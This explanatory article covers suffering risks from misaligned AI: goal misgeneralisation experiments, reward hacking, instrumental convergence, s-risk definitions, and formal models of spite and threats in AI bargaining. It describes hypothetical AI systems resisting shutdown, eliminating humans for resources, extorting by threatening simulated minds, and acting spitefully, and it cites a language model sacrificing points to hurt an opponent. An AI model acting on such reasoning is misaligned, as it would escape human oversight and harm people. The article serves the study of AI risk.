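# Suffering risks from misaligned AI: spite, threats and conflict with humanity

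## Misaligned AI, goals and digital minds

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Most writing on the dangers of misaligned AI is about human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. A smaller literature, which took shape only in the 2010s, covers suffering risk, the risk of an outcome that contains suffering on a cosmically significant scale. An AI system might bring about such an outcome without aiming to cause suffering, for example by running enormous numbers of minds as labour. It might also cause the suffering deliberately, out of spite (a desire to frustrate what others want as an end in itself), to carry out a threat, or during a war. The deliberate cases need more explaining, because the standard account of misaligned AI gives little reason to expect them.

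### What it means for an AI system to have a goal

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a system as aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. This widely used definition depends on what the system is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* compares an aligned AI to a well-meaning human assistant, who tries to work out the right thing to do but may fail. "We" is imprecise, since developers, users and the public can want different things. Here it means the system's principals, the people on whose behalf it is supposed to act.

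An AI can "try" or "want" in the sense this argument needs without having an inner life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) treat preferences as part of a convenient explanation of behaviour. If the easiest way to predict a chess program is to suppose that it wants to win and believes certain things about the board, then it has that preference in the relevant sense, whether or not it feels anything.

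Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea more exact. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and gets adjusted so as to earn more of it. Given a record of a program's behaviour, they compare two explanations. On one, the program is an agent that optimises some reward R, and the probability of its behaviour is an average over the candidate rewards:

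P(behaviour | agent) = Σ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

If the program is a device that follows a fixed rule and optimises nothing, the probability of its behaviour is an average over such rules. The program counts as goal-directed if the behaviour is more probable on the hypothesis that it is an agent pursuing a goal. Bayes' rule then shows which goal R fits best, since the probability of R given the behaviour is proportional to P(behaviour | R) × P(R). Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities explicitly for a small grid world. In their larger experiments, they instead proposed a plausible goal and checked it against what the program did.

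An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Most people, for example, want money instrumentally. An agent drops an instrumental goal when it no longer serves a terminal one. This matters for harm because an AI that hurts people only to gain something has a reason to stop once the gain disappears, while an AI that wants to hurt people as an end in itself does not.

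### How training produces goals nobody intended

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals indirectly, by choosing a training signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the system until its behaviour scores well. The signal may reward the wrong thing, and researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits this flaw. Even a faultless signal can leave a system with the wrong goal if pursuing that goal would have earned the same reward during training as pursuing the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

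In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin gave a reward, which was 10, so the reward matched the intended goal exactly. When they then put the coin in random places, the program still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something like "move right". Further tests supported this interpretation over "move to the tall wall".

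A program that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so a raw count of coins is misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and a program trained in the usual way did only about 3.6 percentage points better. Even that difference may come from the trained program being good at staying alive.

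This toy case is easy to fix once someone knows what to look for. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the program to learn to find them anywhere. Both fixes depend on the trainer noticing that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are different goals. Nobody can list all such pairs of goals in advance for a system that acts throughout human society.

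According to Langosco and colleagues, two conditions are necessary for the failure. Training must be varied enough to produce real competence, and there must be a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Both conditions are easily met. Training tends to settle on the proxy when it is simpler to learn than the intended goal or is rewarded more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who care about food and love. In another of their experiments, the program was rewarded only for opening chests and needed keys to do so. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the program pursued them as if they were an end in themselves, gathering all of them before it opened the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

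Goal misgeneralisation is well demonstrated in small programs but much less well measured in the large current systems that people worry about. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies by the quality of their evidence and rated goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible". This means that evidence for it exists but has serious limits, such as artificial test settings. The rating is not an estimate of probability, and the review covered systems only up to mid-2025.

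### Why indifference is the usual expectation

Training can give an AI a goal its developers did not intend, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence puts almost no limit on what that goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any terminal goal. A highly capable machine's only goal could be to calculate the digits of pi or to maximize the number of paperclips in existence, neither of which concerns people. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, argues that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most failures of alignment are unlikely to produce an AI that aims to increase it.

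A powerful system that is indifferent to humans is still dangerous. Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a wide range of terminal goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same instrumental ones. The agent can achieve more if it stays in operation, keeps its goals unchanged, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. A machine that calculates pi can produce more digits with more computers, which require matter and energy. Humans are made of usable matter, they occupy a planet full of it, and they might switch the machine off. If the machine expected to calculate more digits without people, it would have a reason to get rid of them, even if it had been cooperative before.

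An AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi has no reason to be cruel, because keeping people alive to hurt them would use resources without producing any digits. The expected result is that people die or live on with no say in what happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and that some think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Permanent loss of control would not necessarily mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

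The weak step in the argument from indifference is the one from possible goals to likely ones. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals could exist, but training produces proxies for what the developers wanted rather than drawing goals at random from all the possible ones. Developers now train AI systems on human writing and reward them for pleasing human judges, so the systems may well pick up proxies that involve people, such as gaining people's approval or obedience. Such a goal isn't malicious, but it isn't indifferent to people in the way that a paperclip count is. DiGiovanni makes a related point about near misses, AIs whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces suffering. An AI has to register suffering as an important feature of the world before an error can make it seek suffering out.

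Bostrom also limits his boldest claims about unlimited expansion to a superintelligence with no serious rival. He writes that when several powerful agents face one another, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways not yet fully understood. Threats and wars arise between such agents, so the case for expecting AI to be indifferent is weakest there.

### Utility, and outcomes worse than nothing

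Reasoning about threats and wars requires a way to write down what each side wants. A utility function does this by giving every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. These numbers don't measure feelings. Under uncertainty, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results.

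An outcome is worse than nothing for an agent if, given the choice, the agent would take nothing instead. "Nothing" here means that it is as if the agent and all it cares about had never existed. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent values nothing at 0, a good settlement at 10 and an outcome it dreads at −50. Someone offers it a choice between nothing for certain and a gamble that brings the dreaded outcome with probability p and the good settlement otherwise. The gamble is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p, so the agent prefers nothing when p is greater than one in six.

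The zero is a convention, though. As Shulman and Bostrom note, the standard construction, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, lets one multiply all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, and add any constant, without changing any of the agent's choices. Doubling the three numbers above and adding 100 gives 120, 100 and 0. None of these is negative, yet the agent still turns down the gamble at the same probability of one in six. A negative utility is therefore meaningful only after we have decided to put zero at "nothing". The same freedom makes it hard to compare agents, because one agent's −50 and another's have no common unit until somebody supplies one.

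Some agents cannot face an outcome worse than nothing. For example, an AI whose utility is simply the number of paperclips can do no worse than zero paperclips. Humans can face outcomes far worse than nothing, since most people can imagine a life they would rather not have had, and so could an AI that cared about people. In a conflict between humanity and the paperclip AI, only humanity would risk an outcome it considers far worse than nothing.

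### Digital minds

How much suffering is possible depends on how many minds can suffer, and the literature covers digital minds as well as biological ones. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may be able to have experiences. It could be a software copy of a human brain or an AI with its own design.

Shulman and Bostrom explain why digital minds could come to matter so much. Software can be copied exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries, until hardware ran short. Computer clocks also tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that a humanlike digital mind could probably think at least thousands of times faster than a person. To use invented figures again, ten million copies running at a thousand times human speed would live through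 ten billion years of experience in one calendar year, more than all living humans combined.

Digital minds might also have more intense experiences, though Shulman and Bostrom consider this more speculative. An animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce within seconds in a fire, and no meal or mating gains it anything comparable so quickly. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, but only as strong as was useful. An engineered mind need not have those limits. Shulman and Bostrom focus mostly on very happy minds, but they grant that misery outside the human range might be possible too.

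Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a digital mind could feel anything, and no agreed test settles the question. Functionalist theories hold that consciousness depends on how a mind's processing is organised, so the right program would be conscious on any hardware. Global workspace theory, which identifies consciousness with information broadcast to many specialised processes at once, is usually read this way. Other philosophers tie consciousness to living bodies. Integrated information theory ties it to the physical causal structure of the machine, and its proponents conclude that an ordinary computer would feel almost nothing, whatever program it ran. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, while DiGiovanni calls the capacity of digital minds to suffer philosophically controversial. *Digital Minds* adds that the designs that give rise to consciousness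 may have little commercial value, in which case few people would have a reason to build them. A mind without feelings could still have preferences, and some accounts of welfare would count frustrating them as a harm, though the mind would not suffer.

### What deliberate suffering would require

To cause suffering on purpose and on a vast scale, a misaligned AI would need enough power that nobody could stop it, access to very large numbers of minds that can suffer, and a reason to hurt them. A goal like counting paperclips does not supply that reason by itself. The reason could be terminal, if training had left the AI with a preference for harming or thwarting others. It could also be instrumental, if hurting those minds helped the AI win a conflict, or if the AI had threatened somebody who cares about them, the threat had failed, and the AI was bound to carry it out. The indifference argument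 makes a terminal reason look unlikely. It is much weaker against an instrumental reason, because an AI that cares only about paperclips could still make a threat if it expected to gain paperclips by doing so.

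## What a suffering risk is and how it differs from extinction

The idea of a suffering risk, or s-risk, began with a worry about space travel. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) asked whether the spread of humans or their machines beyond Earth would increase or reduce suffering, and he described three ways it could greatly increase it. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, even though most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. Scientists or AI systems might run simulations detailed enough for the creatures inside them to feel pain. Large computations might also depend on suffering subroutines, component programs that resemble the pain mechanisms in our brains closely enough to suffer. Tomasik added a fourth category for possibilities nobody has thought of yet. In the three cases he described, nobody seeks the suffering itself, and all three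 could happen with humans in control.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the case more formally in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), where they credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They were unhappy with the older concept of existential risk, which Bostrom had defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His definition puts an empty universe and a universe full of misery in the same category, and in practice people often said "existential risk" when they meant extinction. Althaus and Gloor also added a route that isn't on Tomasik's list. An uncompassionate faction in conflict with a compassionate one can extort it by threatening to create suffering.

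The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) is based on a talk Max Daniel gave at an effective altruism conference. He began with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man named Matt has the job of persuading digital copies of people to run their owners' smart homes. When one copy refuses, Matt speeds up her clock so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this to make her obey, not because he particularly wants her to suffer. Daniel thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI with suffering as its terminal goal. He was more worried about accidents, and about agents who harm each other or third parties while competing for the same resources.

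### Two definitions

The early texts define suffering risks in two ways, which don't always cover the same outcomes. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, require "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", meaning an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Althaus and Gloor define suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. Their essay originally used the astronomical wording, which they replaced with the relative definition in a later revision. The published version of Daniel's talk contains both.

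Under the astronomical definition, an outcome qualifies if it would contain far more suffering than all of Earth's history. Nobody knows exactly how high this threshold is, because that depends on which animals can suffer and how much, but it doesn't change when someone revises their forecast of the future.

The relative definition depends on forecasts because it compares an outcome with expected future suffering, which is an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a future with 10^30 suffering minds and otherwise expects no suffering. Her expected number of suffering minds is 10^28, so the bad future is a hundred times worse than her expectation. A colleague who gives the same future a 50% chance finds it only twice as bad as he expected. If a third person expects 10^33 suffering minds from other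 causes, the 10^30 minds are only a thousandth of what she already expects.

The relative definition is awkward for describing scenarios because people have to agree on a forecast of everything else before they can agree on what counts. It's better suited to setting priorities, because it reserves the term for suffering large enough to affect a decision about the long-term future. Althaus and Gloor also restrict the comparison to "action-relevant" suffering, meaning suffering that somebody could do something about. Suffering in a region of the universe that nothing from Earth can ever reach therefore doesn't raise the threshold for a suffering risk.

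### Scope, severity and existential risk

Bostrom sorted risks by scope, or how many individuals an outcome affects, and severity, or how badly it affects each of them. In Sotala and Gloor's version of his chart, a stolen car is personal in scope and endurable in severity, one person's death is personal and terminal, a thinner ozone layer is global and endurable, and human extinction is global and terminal. Bostrom's 2013 chart had room for a further level of severity, "hellish", but he didn't put any concrete outcomes there. Sotala and Gloor added prolonged torture followed by death, for one person, and a "global hellscape", for everyone. Daniel extended the scope axis from all future human generations to all sentient life in the universe.

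The chart assumes that some fates are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor support this with a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated conditions such as depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. The patients were imagining these conditions, so they may have misjudged what living with them would be like. Better evidence comes from people who do live with severe illness, some of whom choose euthanasia where the law allows it. Extending the claim from individuals to civilisations relies on an analogy, which seems fairly safe if most members of a civilisation would rather not have lived.

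Whether a suffering risk is also an existential risk depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. Daniel introduced suffering risks as the worst kind of existential risk, but a 2019 revision of his text allows for an exception. If a universe were one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say humanity had fulfilled its potential. Nothing would have curtailed that potential, so there would be a suffering risk without an existential one. Someone who thinks a future with so much misery can't fulfil humanity's potential would count every suffering risk as an existential risk. More facts about the universe wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

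The distinction between suffering risks and existential risks matters less for misaligned AI. An AI that permanently takes control from humanity curtails humanity's potential on nearly any view, so any vast suffering it then causes is also part of an existential catastrophe.

Extinction is easier to separate from suffering, because whether humanity dies out and whether there is vast suffering are different questions. All four combinations of answers are possible with advanced AI:

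| | No vast suffering | Vast suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity dies out** | An AI kills everyone and fills the galaxy with paperclips, using machines that feel nothing | An AI kills everyone, then runs enormous numbers of simulated minds that suffer |
| **Humanity survives** | An aligned AI helps people to settle other planets and builds nothing that can suffer | People stay in control, but their economy runs on vast numbers of AI workers that suffer |

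An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction or vast suffering. For example, an AI could leave people alive and reasonably comfortable but with no say in their future.

### Three hard cases

Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. They count it as a suffering risk but not as an existential risk. Only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, but that is still more than a thousand trillion unhappy beings for every person alive today. If each of them suffers severely, the event very plausibly meets the astronomical definition, however many happy beings exist. Whether it meets the relative definition is less clear than Althaus and Gloor suggest, because that depends on how much suffering people should otherwise expect. The event multiplies the total by about 100,000 if they should otherwise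 expect 10^20 suffering beings, but adds only a thousandth of one percent if they should expect 10^30.

A cruel regime that makes eight billion people miserable for one lifetime and then collapses is harder to classify. It looks like the global hellscape on Sotala and Gloor's chart, and it is what they call a net suffering outcome, in which people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber those whose lives are mostly happy. But it seems to fall short of their definition of a suffering risk, because eight billion miserable lives don't vastly exceed all the suffering there has been on Earth. They cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012 alone. Baumann (2018) says in *A typology of s-risks* that even animal farming doesn't qualify, because a suffering risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

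The regime would have to last much longer to meet the astronomical definition. If it ruled a population of that size for a billion years, about 10^17 people would live and die under it. On the relative definition, even the one-lifetime regime might qualify for someone certain that minds will never exist in large numbers beyond Earth, since it could make up much of the suffering they expect. But anyone who sees a one-in-a-million chance of 10^25 suffering minds has to expect at least 10^19 of them on average, and the regime adds less than a billionth to that. The one-lifetime regime would still be one of the worst things ever to happen to people, but it is too small to count as a suffering risk. This is one reason why discussions of suffering risk are so often about minds that don't exist yet.

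An AI that kills everyone and then runs simulated minds that suffer has caused an extinction, and if there are enough of those minds, it has also caused astronomical suffering. The two harms have different victims, and the suffering could have far more of them. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. A single simulation of eight billion people for one lifetime would fall short of astronomical suffering for the same reason as the regime. The victims may also be hard to count. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a 2026 paper on AI consciousness, takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how many subjects of experience one AI system supports. The answer affects the scale of the risk, as the paper points out, and a test that relies on the number of minds can't be precise without it.

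### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

Baumann divides suffering risks into three kinds by how they come about. An incidental suffering risk arises when an efficient way of achieving some goal happens to involve a lot of suffering, as when an AI runs huge numbers of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology. An agential suffering risk arises when somebody intends the harm, as when a dictator with advanced technology tortures people he hates. A natural suffering risk involves no powerful agent, for instance if wild animals lead miserable lives on many planets. If humans had put the animals there, Baumann would call the risk incidental. He worries least about the natural kind, since we see no sign of life elsewhere and have little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale.

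Spite and carried-out threats are both agential because the agent causes the harm deliberately, but only a spiteful agent wants the harm for its own sake. An agent that makes a threat wants the other side to give in, and may care about suffering only as leverage. Baumann's examples of the agential kind include sadism, vengeance for real or imagined wrongs, and threats to bring about the worst possible outcome in an escalating war.

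A rough test for telling incidental from agential suffering is whether the plan would work as well if the minds involved felt nothing. An AI that simulates people to predict their behaviour could use unfeeling simulations just as well, if they gave the same predictions. A threat to torture those simulated people would lose its force if everyone knew they couldn't feel it. Worker programs that learn from pain are a borderline case. Baumann treats their suffering as incidental, because the aim is efficient learning and the suffering is a by-product.

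Whether suffering is incidental or deliberate affects which remedies could work. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by the writer West that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people farm animals cruelly because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. This is a reasonable ground for hope about incidental suffering, since an efficient, painless alternative might be enough to end it. Such an alternative wouldn't help with spite or threats, because the agent needs its victims to suffer.

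Sotala and Gloor use a different classification for suffering caused by a superintelligence. They list suffering subroutines, flawed realisation (another name for a near miss) and mind crime (Bostrom's term for wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computation). They put both extortion and research simulations under mind crime because the victims could be the same sort of mind. Baumann's division is more useful for thinking about an AI's motives, since it separates an AI that doesn't care about the minds it creates from one that creates them to hurt somebody.

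### Simulations as a means to an end

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to be cruel, but it might still cause suffering by creating minds for other purposes. Daniel suggests that it might want to know whether aliens are likely to interfere with its paperclips. To find out, it would need to know how often life gives rise to intelligence, and Earth provides only one example. It could get more by simulating evolution many times on different kinds of planet. If detailed enough, each simulation would repeat the suffering of hundreds of millions of years of animal life.

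An AI might also run simulations to prepare for war. Tomasik points to Monte Carlo tree search, a method by which game-playing programs try out many possible continuations of a game and favour the moves that tend to turn out well. An AI that expected to fight could similarly simulate many possible battles and negotiations. If it needed to predict its opponents' actions accurately, it might have to run simulations so detailed that the simulated opponents were conscious. Tomasik expects something better to replace Monte Carlo tree search, but he doubts that planning will ever do without simulations of some sort.

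An AI might also need workers. Sotala and Gloor reason that since evolution settled on pain as a way to guide behaviour, pain may be the simplest solution, and an AI that designs worker programs could arrive at it too. They add that the workers might get little happiness in return. On one psychological theory, bad feelings trigger specific responses such as flight, while good feelings lead an individual to play, explore and build up skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers would have more use for the specific responses than for this broader behaviour. The claim about happiness rests on a single hypothesis about human emotions, and there may be no reason for it to apply to programs that an AI designs from scratch.

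All of these scenarios assume that the AI couldn't do the job as well without conscious minds, which may be wrong. Weather forecasters make predictions without simulating every molecule of air, and a very capable AI might predict people or evolution from coarse models that feel nothing. Althaus and Gloor reply, in effect, that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goal. How often it would do so depends on what it takes to suffer. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create a lot of suffering without noticing. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, this would happen less often.

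Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that the same processes could also create happy minds. Tomasik thinks some paperclip-style AIs would cause more suffering than an AI with humane goals, and others would cause less, especially those that aim to minimise something, such as cancer or death. So the argument from simulations gives a reason to doubt that a future with an indifferent AI would be free of suffering, but it doesn't establish that such an AI would produce more suffering than happiness.

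### Neglected, or too speculative?

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) argues that AI governance has largely overlooked large-scale intense suffering, mainly because of a failure of values rather than a technical failure. The paper divides the danger into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Its scenarios for misaligned AI include inflicting suffering to secure compliance, to deter or to retaliate, all of which are agential. But it particularly emphasizes AI with flawed values. For example, an AI that faithfully adopted today's values could expand factory farming and make our indifference to it permanent.

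Their list is much broader than either definition of suffering risk. It includes unemployment, addictive products and workplace surveillance, as well as the killing of humans. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* makes a similar complaint about neglect but grants that existing governance already deals with safety, economic disruption and existential risk. The complaint therefore seems most convincing for cases outside these categories, such as digital minds that suffer as a by-product or as part of a conflict.

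*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on robot rights, argues that ethicists give too much attention to speculative artificial minds and too little to documented harms to people. This objection applies even more strongly to suffering risks, because nobody has ever observed one, the scenarios depend on technology that may never exist, and there is no feedback to show whether an attempt to prevent one has worked.

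Althaus and Gloor argue that vast suffering could come about in many different ways, so it may be fairly likely overall even if each scenario is improbable. To use invented numbers, if ten independent scenarios each had a 2% chance of happening, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one happens. But the actual scenarios aren't independent, because most of them require digital minds that can suffer. If there were only a 10% chance that such minds are possible, the chance that at least one of the scenarios requiring them happens could be no higher than 10%, however many there were.

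The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should suffering reducers focus on AI* describes another reply, that the stakes are high enough to justify concern even when the probabilities are uncertain. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which the badness of hell is supposed to outweigh any doubt about whether it exists. Daniel rejects that comparison. He says the concern rests on scientific theories and ordinary evidence about the world, and requires no technology beyond what people who worry about AI already discuss. He's right that the concern isn't an arbitrary fantasy, but he understates the extra assumption behind most scenarios of astronomical suffering, which is that some machines will be able to feel. An AI could drive humanity extinct even if no machine ever felt anything.

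Even a well-founded risk might be useless as a guide to action if nobody can tell what would reduce it. DiGiovanni calls this problem cluelessness, because the effects of an action today may compound, fade or reverse unpredictably over the centuries. He proposes looking for persistent states, which the world could enter fairly soon and then not leave for a very long time. One example would be an AI that had locked in its goals and could prevent anyone from changing them. To make such a state less likely, people need to predict only what leads to it, not everything that happens afterwards. DiGiovanni concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which persistent states are most prone to vast suffering.

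The concept of a suffering risk changes which precautions look worthwhile. Daniel gives the example of ensuring that a superintelligent AI shuts itself down by default after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, since a thousand years is ample time to kill everyone, but it would end suffering that might otherwise continue for billions of years. Disaster shelters, by contrast, make it more likely that somebody survives but, as far as anyone can tell, do little to improve the future that the survivors build.

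## What it means for an agent to be spiteful

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". "Intrinsically" means that the frustration is a terminal goal. The motivation need only arise under some conditions, so an agent can count as spiteful even if it behaves well nearly all the time.

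Macé and colleagues give three examples of spiteful agents. An agent with generalised spite wants to frustrate other agents, whoever they are. A vengeful agent wants to harm those it believes have wronged it or broken some norm. An agent with group-specific spite wants to harm members of a particular group. Vengefulness and group-specific spite can stay hidden for a long time, since an agent may show no malice until somebody provokes it or it meets the group it hates.

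### Telling spite from similar motives

*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, at least in some contexts. To see how this differs from spite, suppose a gardener promises a dying woman that he'll look after her roses, then digs them up after her death. He has frustrated her wish but can't make her suffer, so this could satisfy spite but not sadism. Similarly, an agent could spite an AI that has preferences but no feelings, but could never make it suffer. People often act from both motives at once. Buhler's example of "spiteful sadism" is someone who makes a show of eating meat because it upsets a vegetarian. Spite leads to suffering mainly because creatures that can suffer nearly always want not to, so hurting them is an effective way to frustrate them. But a spiteful agent might be just as satisfied with wrecking their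 plans or killing them.

Punishment can look like spite, but an agent that punishes only as a deterrent wants to change what others do later. Suppose a thief is about to leave for good, punishing him would leave the punisher worse off, and nobody else would ever hear of it. A punisher who cares only about deterrence, and isn't bound by an earlier commitment, lets him go, whereas a vengeful one punishes him anyway. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, illustrate the distinction with two older animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food when the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more, however the partner got it. Watson and colleagues interpret the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. The capuchins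 seem to have resented the partner having more, but the chimpanzees' behaviour is harder to interpret, because theft would provoke a vengeful animal as well as one that wanted to prevent more theft.

A sufficiently spiteful agent will accept a loss to harm a rival, while a ruthless competitor harms rivals only for what it gains. Suppose each can have either 6 points while its rival gets 9, or 5 points while its rival gets 1, and nothing further depends on who is ahead. The competitor takes the 6 and the spiteful agent takes the 5. If there were a prize for the higher score, the competitor would take the 5 too, which makes spite difficult to identify in games. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a game in which the language model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower an opponent's score after the opponent had made an aggressive move. The paper calls this spite-driven, but one exchange can't show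 whether the model wanted the opponent to do badly or was trying to win.

A button that harms a million people and destroys one paperclip could distinguish a spiteful AI from an indifferent one. An AI that cares only about paperclips would never press it, but a spiteful AI might. Neither would press a button that saves a million people and destroys one paperclip, so an AI's refusal to help people is not evidence of spite.

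### Spite in a bargain

A simple formula for spite is

U = x − s × y

where x is the agent's own share of something, y is the other party's share, and s is the strength of the spite. An agent with s = 0 cares only about its own share. With s = 0.5, it would give up anything less than half a unit to deprive the other party of one. For a vengeful agent, s is zero until somebody wrongs it, and for an agent with group-specific spite, s depends on whom it is dealing with. Measuring both shares in the same units, such as money or land, gets around the problem that two agents' utilities have no common scale.

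Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parties have 10 to divide and that a fight would leave each of them with 2. An agent that accepts a share x leaves 10 − x for the other side. It prefers this to fighting, or is indifferent, if

x − s(10 − x) ≥ 2 − 2s

which rearranges to x ≥ (2 + 8s)/(1 + s). The table gives the smallest acceptable share for several strengths of spite, along with how much utility the agent would lose by fighting instead of splitting the 10 equally.

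| Strength of spite (s) | Smallest share the agent accepts | Utility lost by fighting instead of taking 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −3 (a gain) |

Two selfish parties could settle on any division that gives each of them between 2 and 8. If both have s = 0.5, the range shrinks to between 4 and 6, and if both have s = 1, only an equal split is acceptable to both. If both have s above 1, each insists on more than half, so no division satisfies them both. More generally, some division is acceptable to both sides only if the product of their s values is at most 1. A party with s = 2 can still settle with one whose s is 0.5, by taking 6 and leaving 4.

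That condition doesn't depend on the size of the prize or on how destructive the fight is. Two parties with s above 1 would refuse every division of the 10 even if fighting left each of them with only 0.1, whereas a more destructive war normally gives both sides more reason to make peace. They could, however, agree to destroy the entire 10. If both have s = 2 and fighting leaves each with 2, each values the fight at 2 − 4 = −2 and the destruction at zero, so both prefer the destruction.

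Milder spite makes mistakes more dangerous, though it doesn't cause a fight by itself. Suppose a selfish party can make one final offer and doesn't know how spiteful its counterpart is. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the counterpart is selfish and will accept 2, and a 20% chance that the counterpart has s = 0.5 and will fight if offered less than 4. Offering 4 guarantees the first party 6. Offering 2 leaves it with 8 if the counterpart accepts and 2 if they fight, which is 6.8 on average. So it offers 2, and one time in five the result is a fight, even though both sides would have preferred an equal split to fighting.

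Macé and colleagues expect spite to contribute to costly conflict in two ways. A spiteful agent minds the destruction of resources less, because some of them would have gone to its opponent. It also enjoys winning more, because the opponent ends up with less. They point out that spite doesn't by definition make a conflict more damaging when it happens. Going by the formula, it often could, since a spiteful agent has a reason to choose the more harmful way of fighting.

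In the example, nobody's share can fall below zero. Real victims can face outcomes they consider worse than nothing, and the minus sign in the formula turns these into gains for the spiteful agent. If an agent with s = 0.5 imposes an outcome worth −50 to its victim, on the scale used for the shares, it gains 25. It would give up anything less than 25 of its own to do this, even with no bargain or dispute involved. Spite can therefore cause suffering directly, as well as cause war.

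### When conflict costs an agent nothing

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls conflict costly when everyone involved would prefer some other outcome. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He describes two kinds of agent for which conflict might not be costly in this sense. A purely spiteful agent behaves as though its only aim were to minimise another agent's utility. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it wants.

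Pure spite is the limit of the formula as s grows without bound. The smallest share the agent accepts then approaches 8, which would leave the other party with 2, the same as it would get from fighting. A purely spiteful agent rejects any deal that would leave the other party better off than fighting, so the other party has nothing to gain from agreeing.

Unlike a spiteful agent, an unforgiving agent may not care at all what the other party gets. If it insists on 7 out of 10, a flexible counterpart can avoid a fight by accepting 3. But if two unforgiving agents both insist on 7, they behave as if they had committed to incompatible demands, even though neither chose to make a commitment.

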